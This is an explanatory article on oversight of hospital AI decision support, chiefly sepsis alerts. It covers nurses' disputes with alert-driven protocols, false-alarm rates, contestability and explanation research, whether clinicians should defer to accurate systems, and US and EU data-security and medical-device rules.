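# Oversight of Hospital AI and the Clinician's Right to Challenge It

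## What happens when a clinician disagrees with a hospital's AI?

Many hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise the people who treat their patients, usually through a clinical decision support system. This software gives a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other licensed health professional) a prediction, alert, classification or recommendation about a patient's care. Regulators and hospital managers check these tools for data security, accuracy and compliance with the law. Clinicians who have to act on the outputs also want to be able to question or reject them without punishment. These two aims can conflict when a clinician examines a patient and concludes that the output, or what the hospital wants done about it, is wrong.

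### Two nurses, two sepsis alerts

A few years ago, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. Following hospital protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026), the charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead,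 a drug that raised her blood pressure without the extra fluid.

An earlier account, Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), has a different ending, in which the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician stepped in. The alert, the protocol, the objection and the physician's intervention are the same in both accounts. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case but told Scientific American that the hospital regards AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams". It is not known whether the fluids would have hurt this woman. According to a University of Maryland School of Medicine summary, a 2022 meta-analysis found similar outcomes for fluid-overloaded sepsis patients whether they received more or less than the standard volume, though all the underlying studies were retrospective.

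Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California, also thought a sepsis alert had led to the wrong instruction, but she complied. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, gives her account. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not allowed for her patient's leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and she could be disciplined if she departed from it and was wrong. So she drew the patient's blood for a test, which came back negative. Drawing the blood exposed him to a risk of infection and could add to his costs.

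UC Davis described its rules differently, saying that the steps after an alert are recommended, not required, and that a nurse who disagrees should use clinical judgment and contact the physician. It also said that a nurse who goes against an algorithm risks discipline only if the decision is "blatantly against standards of care". The standard of care is the level of care legally expected of a reasonably competent professional in the circumstances. The difference between the two descriptions matters because a nurse who believes she needs permission will act as if she does, even if the policy doesn't require it.

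Nurses elsewhere report a similar mixture of rules. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests, based on their clinical judgment and scope of practice (the tasks and decisions their licence permits). Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The survey is decent evidence that practice varies, but it doesn't reliably show how common each rule is, because the union campaigns on this issue and the 17% comes to only about 40 people.

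### Output, protocol, override and challenge

The two nurses objected to different things. Hart disputed the fluids, which came from the protocol, the hospital's standing rule about what staff do when the algorithm flags possible sepsis. He did not dispute the flag, so a perfectly accurate alert could have started the same argument. Beebe disputed the flag itself because she thought her patient did not have sepsis.

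Hospitals respond to the same kind of AI output with very different protocols. At St. Luke's University Health Network, a Pennsylvania-based hospital group, a sepsis score above the threshold alerts both the doctor and the nurse to examine the patient (*Leading the Way in Sepsis Prevention*, 2026). In the two children's emergency departments in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), the nurse's alert led staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a short team discussion. A false alarm there takes a few minutes of staff time, but where the protocol goes straight from flag to treatment, it exposes the patient to treatment they don't need.

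American hospitals have a reason to favour a fixed fluid order. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, uses a quality measure called SEP-1 to check whether patients with the most serious sepsis received 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram patient. The Quality Reporting Center (2015), which answers hospitals' questions about the measure, said that patients with end-stage kidney disease were not exempt, but also that "SEP-1 is not a mandate for care" and that physicians should use their judgment. ICD10monitor's *Important Update* explains that the agency later changed the measure so that, from January 2022, a smaller volume could satisfy it if the reason was recorded.

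Guidance from the Quality Reporting Center (2024) lists kidney failure among the acceptable reasons for the exception, but the ordering physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant must document it. A bedside nurse who notices the dialysis catheter therefore cannot record the exception. Some hospitals have made it easy to record for those who can. The instructions in Houston Methodist's *IP Providers* have the person ordering fluids answer whether the dose is 30 millilitres per kilogram and, if not, select a reason in the order form.

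An override is a decision to go against the AI's output, or the hospital's order attached to it, for one patient. In Henderson, it took two people, because Hart could refuse to start the fluids but only the physician could replace them with another treatment. In Sacramento, Beebe drew the blood, so there was no override. Even a correct override does not necessarily change the tool. The next dialysis patient to arrive at Hart's hospital with low blood pressure could have set off the same flag and the same instruction.

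Changing that requires challenging the tool or its protocol, which Beebe has also done. In 2023 UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe, who is also a union representative, used a clause in the union's contract to request a formal discussion with management before the rollout. The nurses asked how the device would perform on different body types and how fast they had to respond to its alerts. Managers said it could help to detect haemorrhagic strokes early. Beebe objected that early signs include slurred speech and difficulty rousing the patient, neither of which the device measured. After about a year UC Davis dropped it. The hospital told Scientific American that it had run the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and found no clear advantage in the alerts. It did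 not credit the nurses' objections, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the decision.

### Why a working tool raises false alarms

Beebe's negative blood test looks like proof of a bad tool. It isn't, and the arithmetic of sepsis alerts explains why.

The most thoroughly documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. Every 15 minutes, the software uses the patient's data to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance. Each health system chooses a threshold, and an alert appears when a patient's score rises above it.

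Tuttle and colleagues ran the model silently at three hospitals in the Boston area, so that clinicians never saw the scores, and compared the scores with what happened in 31,951 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 3.3% of them. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and correctly stayed quiet for 87.6% of the other stays. Those rates sound respectable. Apply them to 1,000 stays:

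- About 33 patients develop sepsis. The model flags 20 of them and misses 13.
- About 967 patients do not. The model flags 12.4% of these, which is 120 people.
- Of the 140 patients flagged, 20 have or will get sepsis, or roughly one in seven.

The software has not malfunctioned. Sepsis is rare among the patients it scores, so even a small error rate among the many who don't have it produces far more false alarms than true warnings. A hospital can raise the alert threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the software will then miss more than 13 of the 33 sepsis cases.

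The one-in-seven figure understates the burden on staff, because the model keeps rescoring the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy, left the model barely better than chance at predicting who would develop sepsis, probably because early false alerts silenced later, correct ones.

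*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, depending on the site. The second version of the model outperformed the first on every measure at every site. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first.

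A clinician who dismissed the alert for every flagged patient in the Boston data would have been right about six times in seven, but would also have rejected every true warning the model gave. One correct override is therefore weak evidence about the clinician's judgment or the tool.

### Oversight and contestability

Oversight means the rules, approvals, audits and monitoring that regulators and hospitals use to control AI tools. It covers data security, accuracy and legal compliance. Data security includes who can access the patient records that the software reads and how the hospital protects them. Accuracy needs to be checked locally. Wong and colleagues found that the score threshold at which a sepsis model caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, and they urge every hospital to test the model on its own patients. Compliance requires that both the tool and the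 way staff use it satisfy the law.

"Human oversight" is a similar but narrower term for a legal or design requirement that a person be able to understand, monitor and stop an AI system. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) adds that the person must have enough information when they need to intervene. It also notes that clinical decisions usually belong to teams, and that rank can keep junior members from sharing opinions and even relevant facts. Hart did speak up, but the charge nurse overruled him, and the outcome then depended on a physician being within earshot.

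Contestability means that a system and its institution let people question an output or the tool itself and get it reconsidered. Reconsideration is the more important part of this definition. If a nurse may object but the objection reaches nobody who can change the order, the threshold or the contract with the supplier, the nurse does not have contestability.

Managers who oversee a tool want staff to use it uniformly and document what they do, while clinicians who challenge it depart from it one patient at a time. There are good medical reasons for uniformity. The 2026 international sepsis guideline recommends that hospitals screen high-risk patients and adopt standard operating procedures for treatment (Guideline Central, 2026). *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of an alert that summoned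 the hospital's rapid response team without anyone deciding whether to call. Inpatient mortality was lower with the automatic calls. This is an association, and the hospital automated calling clinicians to the bedside, which is very different from automating a treatment such as two litres of fluid. Still, the finding is a reason to worry that more patients may die if each person decides whether an alert deserves a response.

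Uniformity has its own price. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from its central monitoring team are false, yet policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. (Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and that decisions remain with care teams.)

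Those who oversee a hospital's AI tool need clinicians to challenge it because their own checks rely on averages and on data the hospital has recorded. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that the models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions. Staff who follow the tool's advice can also distort the checks. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts staff to place those orders, it will look more accurate than it is. The researchers raise this risk for their own study, though sepsis rates at the four sites did not change after the new model was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. Staff who sometimes disagree with the software, and act on it, give the hospital some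 evidence that does not depend on the software. They provide less of it if they develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

Clinicians who challenge a tool need oversight just as much. Beebe said in National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024) that everybody on her unit knew the Epic sepsis alerts were unhelpful. She may well be right, but a unit cannot establish that from its own false alarms, because a tool performing exactly as its validation studies describe would produce them too. Someone has to count alerts, misses and overrides across thousands of patients, which is ordinary oversight work. With the BioButton, the hospital could compare the tool against its existing monitors.

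Nurses' organisations are now asking for a part in both overseeing hospital AI and challenging it. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors. National Nurses United says nurses have a right to override AI when that is clinically appropriate, without the threat of discipline or dismissal, and several American bills would put a version of that right into law.

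## Why ask for contestability when AI can be explained?

An obvious remedy for clinicians' distrust of an AI tool is to build one that explains its outputs, so that a nurse can see why it flagged a patient and decide whether to believe it. An explanation might have helped Beebe, who suspected that the sepsis algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. It would have done little for Hart, who did not dispute the flag but could see the dialysis catheter and needed a way to get the order for fluids changed.

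Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020), in *Shaping Our Tools*, argue that professionals need tools they can challenge, and that transparency and explanation are not enough to make a tool challengeable. Their worked example is software that lawyers use to sift documents during litigation, though they also give examples from medicine. In an earlier draft with the same title, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) applied the argument to clinical decision support.

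### Why learned models are hard to question

Older expert systems contained rules that engineers wrote after consulting specialists, so a doctor could read the rules and point to a bad one. A learned model derives its rules from data. This difference matters most when the model imitates professional judgment. Anyone with the admission records can check whether a patient returned to hospital within 30 days, but it takes medical training to say whether a patient has pneumonia or sepsis. A model that predicts either condition therefore learns from diagnoses that people made, including their mistakes.

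Learned models can also be opaque. A doctor can follow a short decision tree but not a neural network, and has to guess how the network works from its inputs and outputs. This gets harder if the model's behaviour changes, so that the same patient might get a different answer next month.

Kluttz and colleagues treat this changing behaviour as a general feature of predictive algorithms, which overstates it for medicine. A "locked" model, one that stops learning before release, always gives the same output for the same inputs. A locked tool can still be hard to follow in practice. A sepsis score changes as new data arrive, and a hospital can install a new version or move the alert threshold without every nurse knowing.

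### What transparency and explanation leave out

Kluttz and colleagues use American statutes to distinguish several meanings of transparency. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to announce that a record system exists and what it is for. The Freedom of Information Act lets people find out how government systems reach decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to the main reasons for the decision. A hospital could do the equivalent of all three for a sepsis tool and its staff could still not understand how it works, because some algorithms are incomprehensible even to people with full access to the code and data.

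Explanation is supposed to fix this by aiming at understanding instead of disclosure. Kluttz and colleagues test it against a review by the computer scientist Tim Miller of more than 200 social science articles, which found that the explanations people give each other are causal, contrastive, selective and social. They imagine a model that sorts patients into low, medium and high risk of breast cancer:

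- **Causal.** An explanation can say what made the model choose "high risk". It can't say what put the patient at high risk, because the model has learned only correlations.
- **Contrastive.** Explaining why the model chose "high" over "medium" is easier, since developers train it to pick among fixed options.
- **Selective.** If the model uses 500 features, a list of all 500 explains nothing, and the few that matter may differ from one patient to the next.
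- **Social.** An explanation should pass knowledge from one party to another, which may be impossible if the model's logic has no form that a doctor can use.

This argument is about fit, and it doesn't show that explanations are useless. Kluttz and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive on whether explanations improve decisions.

Their other objection is that an explanation, however good, gives the user information but no way to act on it. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) similarly distinguish contestability from "recourse", which some computer scientists define as a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing the inputs. For a sepsis tool, an explanation based on recourse might show that the patient's score would have stayed below the threshold if her heart rate had been ten beats per minute lower. This would not help a nurse who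 thinks the model is wrong to count the heart rate at all, for example because the patient has just walked back from the bathroom.

### Challenge inside the system

Appeals and exception forms exist outside the tool, so people who object to its output do so elsewhere, usually later. Kluttz and colleagues want people to be able to question and correct the tool while they are using it, and for those corrections to improve it. They write that contestability "allows professionals, not just data, to train systems".

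They argue that professionals know things about their work that the data omit, and that a tool that takes corrections can incorporate some of that knowledge. Without corrections, software developers' assumptions can quietly displace the profession's. Professionals who can challenge a tool while using it can also prevent harm that a lawsuit could only assign blame for afterward. They add that their proposal fits American law, which already exempts some software from medical device rules when a professional can independently review its reasoning.

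One of their practical suggestions is that professionals set thresholds where the tool is used, and that the thresholds stay visible. This is sensible for sepsis alerts, because a threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. A nurse who can see the threshold and knows who chose it has something specific to dispute.

The proposal is risky because clinicians who see far more false alarms than true ones may mark many alerts as wrong, including some that are right, and a tool that learned directly from their corrections would get worse at finding sepsis. Somebody has to check the corrections against patients' outcomes before using them to change the tool, so challenge inside the system can't replace slower review outside it. Kluttz and colleagues themselves call contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques".

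### A tool that judged its users

In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz and colleagues take their design ideas largely from *Designing contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017), which describes building an automated assessment and training tool for psychotherapists. The designers worried that managers would use it as a "blunt assessment tool", harming both therapists and patients. Kluttz and colleagues draw three principles from that paper. Developers should improve accuracy by releasing the tool in phases to expert users and encouraging their feedback. Users should be able to break down a summary score and trace each prediction back to its basis. They should also be able to ask questions and record disagreements, while the system monitors itself for patterns of harm that no single case would reveal.

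Hirsch, Soma and Merced then tried a tool of this type on 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors (*It's hard to argue with a computer*, 2018). Each gave a mock session of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out the client's own reasons for change. The software classified what the counsellor said and scored qualities such as empathy. It counted open questions and reflections as good practice, and unsolicited advice and confrontation as bad. Novices seemed willing to accept the scores because the scores looked objective. Experienced counsellors were more likely to question a score that didn't match their own impression of the session. All of them thought the tool could be useful for feedback and supervision, but four feared that workplaces would misuse it.

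The sample is small, and the study doesn't establish that the experienced counsellors were right to object. But it suggests that a right to challenge will be least useful to the people with the least experience. As Lyons and colleagues point out, the therapist in this work is both the expert user and the person the system judges. A nurse is in a similar position if the hospital records every alert she dismisses. The record could show that the alert is bad, but her manager could also use it as evidence that she is bad at her job.

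### From principle to working parts

Later design research has divided contestability into features of a system and practices of the people who build and run it. The features are easier to grasp when applied to a sepsis alert:

- **Built-in safeguards** limit what the software can do alone. A second model could check the first, for example, and send disagreements to a person.
- **Interactive control** lets the nurse correct the output or add a fact it lacks, such as "on dialysis".
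- **Explanations** cover the hospital's rule as well as the score, including why anyone thinks the rule is a good one.
- **Requests for human review** go to someone with the authority to reverse the decision.
- **Tools for outside scrutiny**, such as performance records and documentation, let third parties examine the system as a whole.

The matching practices begin before anyone writes code, when developers assess possible harms and bring in people likely to disagree with them while the design can still change. Developers test the tool during development and monitor it after release, the organisation trains its users, and independent bodies inspect the results. Much of the research behind these lists contains no tests of the proposals, and most of it isn't about a particular workplace. The lists are a reasonable guide to what a hospital might try, but they aren't evidence that any of it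 works.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) tries to specify what the software itself would have to do. A person can contest a single output, the reasoning that led to it, or the entire model. Beebe's complaints cover all three: her patient did not have sepsis, the algorithm had ignored his leukaemia, and the alerts were unhelpful across the unit. Disputing an output doesn't strictly require an explanation, but disputing the reasoning or the model does. The objector must also supply grounds, both sides need a way to exchange them, and the system must be able to change if the objection succeeds.

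Their proposed method, computational argumentation, represents information as arguments, records which of them attack or support others, and calculates which ones stand. In Hart's case, the argument for fluids would be that the patient might have sepsis and had dangerously low blood pressure. His objection, that her kidneys were failing and fluid could collect in her lungs, would attack that argument. If no one answered the objection, the argument for fluids would fall. A physician might answer with the 2022 meta-analysis that found similar outcomes with more or less fluid, and if that answer held, the argument for fluids would stand again. If Hart's objection prevailed, the hospital could write an exception for dialysis patients into the protocol, so that the next nurse would not have to repeat the dispute.

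This usefully leaves a record of why an objection succeeded or failed. But the calculation depends on which arguments people enter and which attacks they accept, and it takes medical judgment to decide whether a meta-analysis of retrospective studies answers a worry about this patient's lungs. Leofante and colleagues also acknowledge that combining the existing pieces into complete systems will take considerable engineering.

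### What can someone contest in a diagnosis?

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) consider contestability from the patient's side. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and Ploug and Holm argue that this right is empty if patients can only say that they disagree. To contest a diagnosis effectively, a patient needs information about four aspects of it: the personal data the system used, the system's possible biases, its performance, and how work is divided between the system and the health professionals. They break these down into 13 pieces of information.

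*Context-dependent Explainability and Contestability for Trustworthy Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Güzey, Uçar and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that recognises two serious conditions in premature babies: late-onset sepsis and necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease. A missed case delays antibiotics, while a false alarm exposes a healthy baby to them unnecessarily and may contribute to antibiotic resistance. Suppose a neonatal unit used the model and it flagged a boy born at 28 weeks.

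| Dimension | What the unit could disclose | A possible ground for objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The model used five facts, including sex and birth weight, and seven measures of heart rate and blood oxygen. The measures came from the bedside monitor in two one-hour periods, when nobody should have been handling him. | A nurse was treating him during one of those hours. |
| Bias | The training data covered 48 babies at one Turkish hospital. Of the 24 ill babies, 14 were boys; of the 24 healthy ones, 9 were. The researchers left out babies with heart disease. | His sex may have raised his score, or he has heart disease and the model has never encountered a baby like him. |
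| Performance | The unit gives the model's error rates and how it measured them, the readings behind the flag, the likeliest alternative, and what would reopen the question. | He has had pauses in breathing since birth, which could produce the same readings without infection. |
| Division of labour | The model raises the flag, a named doctor decides on antibiotics, and the unit states who is legally responsible. | Staff started antibiotics because of the flag, before the doctor had examined him. |

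Even the labels in the training data are open to dispute. Of the 15 babies with sepsis, 8 had negative blood cultures, and doctors had diagnosed those 8 from symptoms and other blood tests. Blood cultures often give both false positives and false negatives.

Güzey and colleagues differ from Ploug and Holm on performance figures, which they leave out of the clinician's display because a figure's validity depends heavily on the dataset behind it. Their display instead compares the baby with others of similar maturity and sex, so that a doctor can check whether his readings resemble those of the ill babies or the healthy ones. With this method they identified cases that two models had misclassified. The demonstration is small, but it shows how a doctor could challenge a model at the bedside without knowing how it works.

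Ploug and Holm claim that their requirements don't make a system less accurate, because nobody has to be able to follow every calculation. This is mostly right, since a hospital can describe the training data of even the most opaque model. It is harder to provide the key inputs behind one patient's result and the probabilities of the alternatives. For an opaque model, another program has to estimate which inputs mattered, and its estimate may be wrong.

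They give the right to contest to patients (for a newborn, his parents would presumably exercise it), and they justify it by patients' interests in privacy, freedom from discrimination and protection from harm. Those reasons don't apply to a clinician, because the data and the body aren't hers. Her grounds are that her licence obliges her to use her judgment and that she may have to answer for the result.

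The list of information also works well for clinicians, since a nurse, like a patient, can't make real use of a right to object without being able to find out what the software considered. The timing differs, because a patient can contest a diagnosis over days or weeks, but Hart had to object before the fluids went in. Clinicians need the key inputs and the alternatives on the screen, while the history of the training data can be kept on file for whoever decides to buy or keep the tool.

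The four dimensions also fit diagnosis better than treatment. Hart could have received satisfactory answers about the sepsis alert's data, bias and performance and still have been right to refuse the fluids. Only the division of labour comes close to covering his complaint, which was that the protocol went from alert to treatment before anyone had considered the patient's kidneys. A clinician's right to challenge has to extend to the actions a hospital ties to an AI output.

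Patients and clinicians may also disagree about whether to follow the AI. Ploug and Holm hold that human diagnoses should be contestable too, because doctors can be biased and can't fully explain their own reasoning either. On that view, a patient could contest a doctor's decision to override the AI.

### Should a clinician defer to a more accurate system?

A clinician who can challenge an AI's output still has to decide when to do so. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) examine this decision through an imaginary case in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease arrives at the emergency department short of breath, and a scan finds a small clot in the lung. An AI system that has been in routine use for five years, with results comparable to those of human clinicians, recommends a full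 dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. Untreated lung clots can kill, but the smallest may not need treatment, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding.

The case for deferring to an AI system is strongest when the system is more accurate than the doctor. Suppose a system gets a yes-or-no diagnosis right 90% of the time, a doctor gets it right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 patients they will disagree on 260, and the system will be right in 180 of those cases and the doctor in 80. If she always defers, 900 patients get the correct diagnosis, compared with 800 if she never does. She can beat 900 by choosing when to override the system, but only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it. Feeling sure is not enough, since she may have felt equally sure in many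 of the 180 cases she got wrong.

Philosophers have defended versions of this view. As Pozzi and colleagues report, Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor's duty to believe what the evidence supports requires her to align her verdict with a superior system's, although they feared this would damage patient-centred medicine. In 2020, Grote and Berens considered a case in which doctor and system are about equally confident. They thought deferring to the system could still be reasonable, because it had probably learned from several experts' opinions.

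Pozzi and colleagues reply that reports of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. That may be a good reason for caution about a particular product, but it is a weak basis for a general position because the argument weakens as the tools improve. Their more durable point is that clinicians may have evidence the system lacks. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, and has heard about a bad experience with blood thinners. The system may have neither fact. A defender of deference can accept this and amend the rule so that clinicians defer unless they have relevant information that the system lacks. Hart's refusal would satisfy that rule if the alert took no account of the catheter. But clinicians can apply the rule only if they know which data the system used, which is the first item on Ploug and Holm's list. Sensible deference therefore requires much of the same information as contestation.

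Average accuracy can also mislead. A system that is right about 90% of all patients may do much worse with those who have leukaemia or are on dialysis, which matters when the clinician is treating one of them.

A system's accuracy is a better reason to defer to it when reading a scan than when choosing a drug. In the lung clot case, the system gives more weight to preventing clots and Dr Parker gives more weight to preventing bleeding. The right balance depends partly on what the patient fears most, so an accuracy score can't settle it. Dr Parker also has to give the patient reasons. "The system is usually right" is a partial reason, but it doesn't explain why this treatment suits this person.

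Many ethical guidelines recommend the opposite policy, which is to let the human overrule the machine. Pozzi and colleagues object that the guidelines rarely say when overruling is justified, so a clinician could reject a reliable output simply because she dislikes algorithms. They found little research on patients harmed by mistaken overrides, so they cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. The example is far from medicine, but it shows that a human veto can sometimes make people less safe.

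Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 that a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system should have to consult another doctor. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which neither can do with the software. In Henderson, the physician who overheard the argument played roughly this role. Pozzi and colleagues answer that an emergency may not allow time for a second opinion, and that the second doctor might prefer a third treatment. The rule also doesn't require a second opinion when the doctor and the system agree. Both can make the same mistake, and the system's agreement may then make the doctor more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

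They propose treating disagreement as a reason to look again. The clinician considers the AI's output as one more piece of evidence, without automatically accepting or dismissing it. She might repeat a test, look for a different cause or adjust the dose. Dr Parker might choose a short course of blood thinners, which has a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. This is good advice when there is time, but a compromise isn't better just because it lies between two opinions. A short course could cause some bleeding without preventing the next clot.

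Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for handling disagreements because the causes vary too much. Hospitals will find that hard to accept, because most of the Epic model's sepsis alerts are false and no ward can investigate each one from scratch. Staff need to know which disagreements deserve a second look and what to do if time runs out. Both answers depend on how often the tool is right about similar patients in the same hospital, which a clinician at the bedside cannot measure.

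## What do regulators and hospitals check before and after an AI tool is used?

The hospital is mostly responsible for finding out how often an AI tool is right about its own patients. Privacy regulators oversee the data the tool reads, and device regulators review some tools before sale, but neither usually monitors the tools once hospitals are using them. If a hospital wanted to buy a sepsis alert like Epic's, which reads the electronic record and rescores every patient through the day, the alert would face checks on data security, accuracy and legal compliance under the law as it stood in early December 2026.

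### Data security: who may read the record?

A sepsis alert needs the vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses of every inpatient, including the large majority who will never develop sepsis. In the United States, two sets of rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) govern access to this information. The Privacy Rule limits who may use or share identifiable health information, and for what purpose. The Security Rule sets out how hospitals must protect electronic records. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, enforces both. It can investigate a complaint or breach, impose fines and require a hospital to correct its practices, but it does not approve tools in advance.

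Before the purchase, the hospital's own security staff must analyse the risks to patient data. If the supplier will handle that data, it must sign a contract to protect the data and report breaches. Once the tool is running, the hospital must give each user a unique identity, restrict access according to people's jobs and log activity in the system. The log is meant to catch intruders, but it may also record which nurse opened an alert and when.

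The Security Rule gives hospitals some latitude. For example, a hospital may leave certain data unencrypted if it documents why encryption is not reasonable and adopts a suitable alternative. In January 2025 the department proposed removing much of this latitude, but it has not adopted the change. The law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government now classes the revision as a "long-term action". Another firm, Troutman (2026), reports that the original target was May 2026 and that more than 100 healthcare organisations asked the department in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal.

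Suppliers of record software make a narrower complaint in the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow current authoritative recommendations, but it doesn't name the standards or the authorities. The objection is reasonable because a hospital can't easily show that it complies with an unnamed standard, although a fixed list would go out of date. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* points out that the existing rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime.

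The department finalised separate changes to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. According to *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026), they strengthen patients' right to see their records and make it easier to share information when coordinating care. They do not complete the security revision, despite the similar names.

European hospitals work under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives health data extra protection. A hospital needs a legal ground for using the data, such as providing care, and must assess the risks before processing health records on a large scale. It generally has 72 hours to report a breach. National data protection authorities can fine a hospital and order it to stop processing the data, which would in effect switch off the sepsis alert. Britain has kept broadly similar rules since leaving the EU.

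Privacy rules can make it harder to check an AI tool's accuracy. Checking whether an alert misses more sepsis in one ethnic group than in another requires linking its scores to patients' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, extends that permission to deployers, including hospitals, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

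### Which tools need approval as medical devices?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks software that counts as a medical device before it is sold. Most developers seek "clearance" by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new type of product with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest products need full premarket approval. The FDA reviews the developer's evidence for a stated use in a stated group of patients. It can refuse permission to sell the product and act against a developer that sells without permission.

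Not all clinical decision support is a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern of signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
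- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

An imaging tool fails the first condition. A sepsis alert that uses only the patient's record may meet it, but the last condition is harder to meet because a nurse who has minutes to respond and sees a score without the reasoning behind it can hardly review its basis independently. The examples of devices in the FDA's 2022 guidance therefore included software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and raises an alarm. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation, provided the clinician can still review the reasons.

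FDA review has been less consistent in practice than in the guidance. Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. In April 2024, the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route. Hospitals could therefore buy either of two tools for much the same purpose, although the FDA had reviewed the evidence for only one.

The EU applies a broader test, with no general exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Its Medical Device Regulation generally places software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. For these classes, the developer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess devices, before it can put a CE mark on the product and sell it.

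| Tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Software that marks a suspected stroke on a brain scan | A device, because it analyses an image | A device that a notified body must assess |
| A sepsis alert that scores patients from their records | A device under the FDA's 2022 guidance, but hospitals have used such alerts without clearance | A device that a notified body must assess |
| Software that compares a record with a published guideline and shows its reasons | Exempt if it meets all four conditions | Usually a device |
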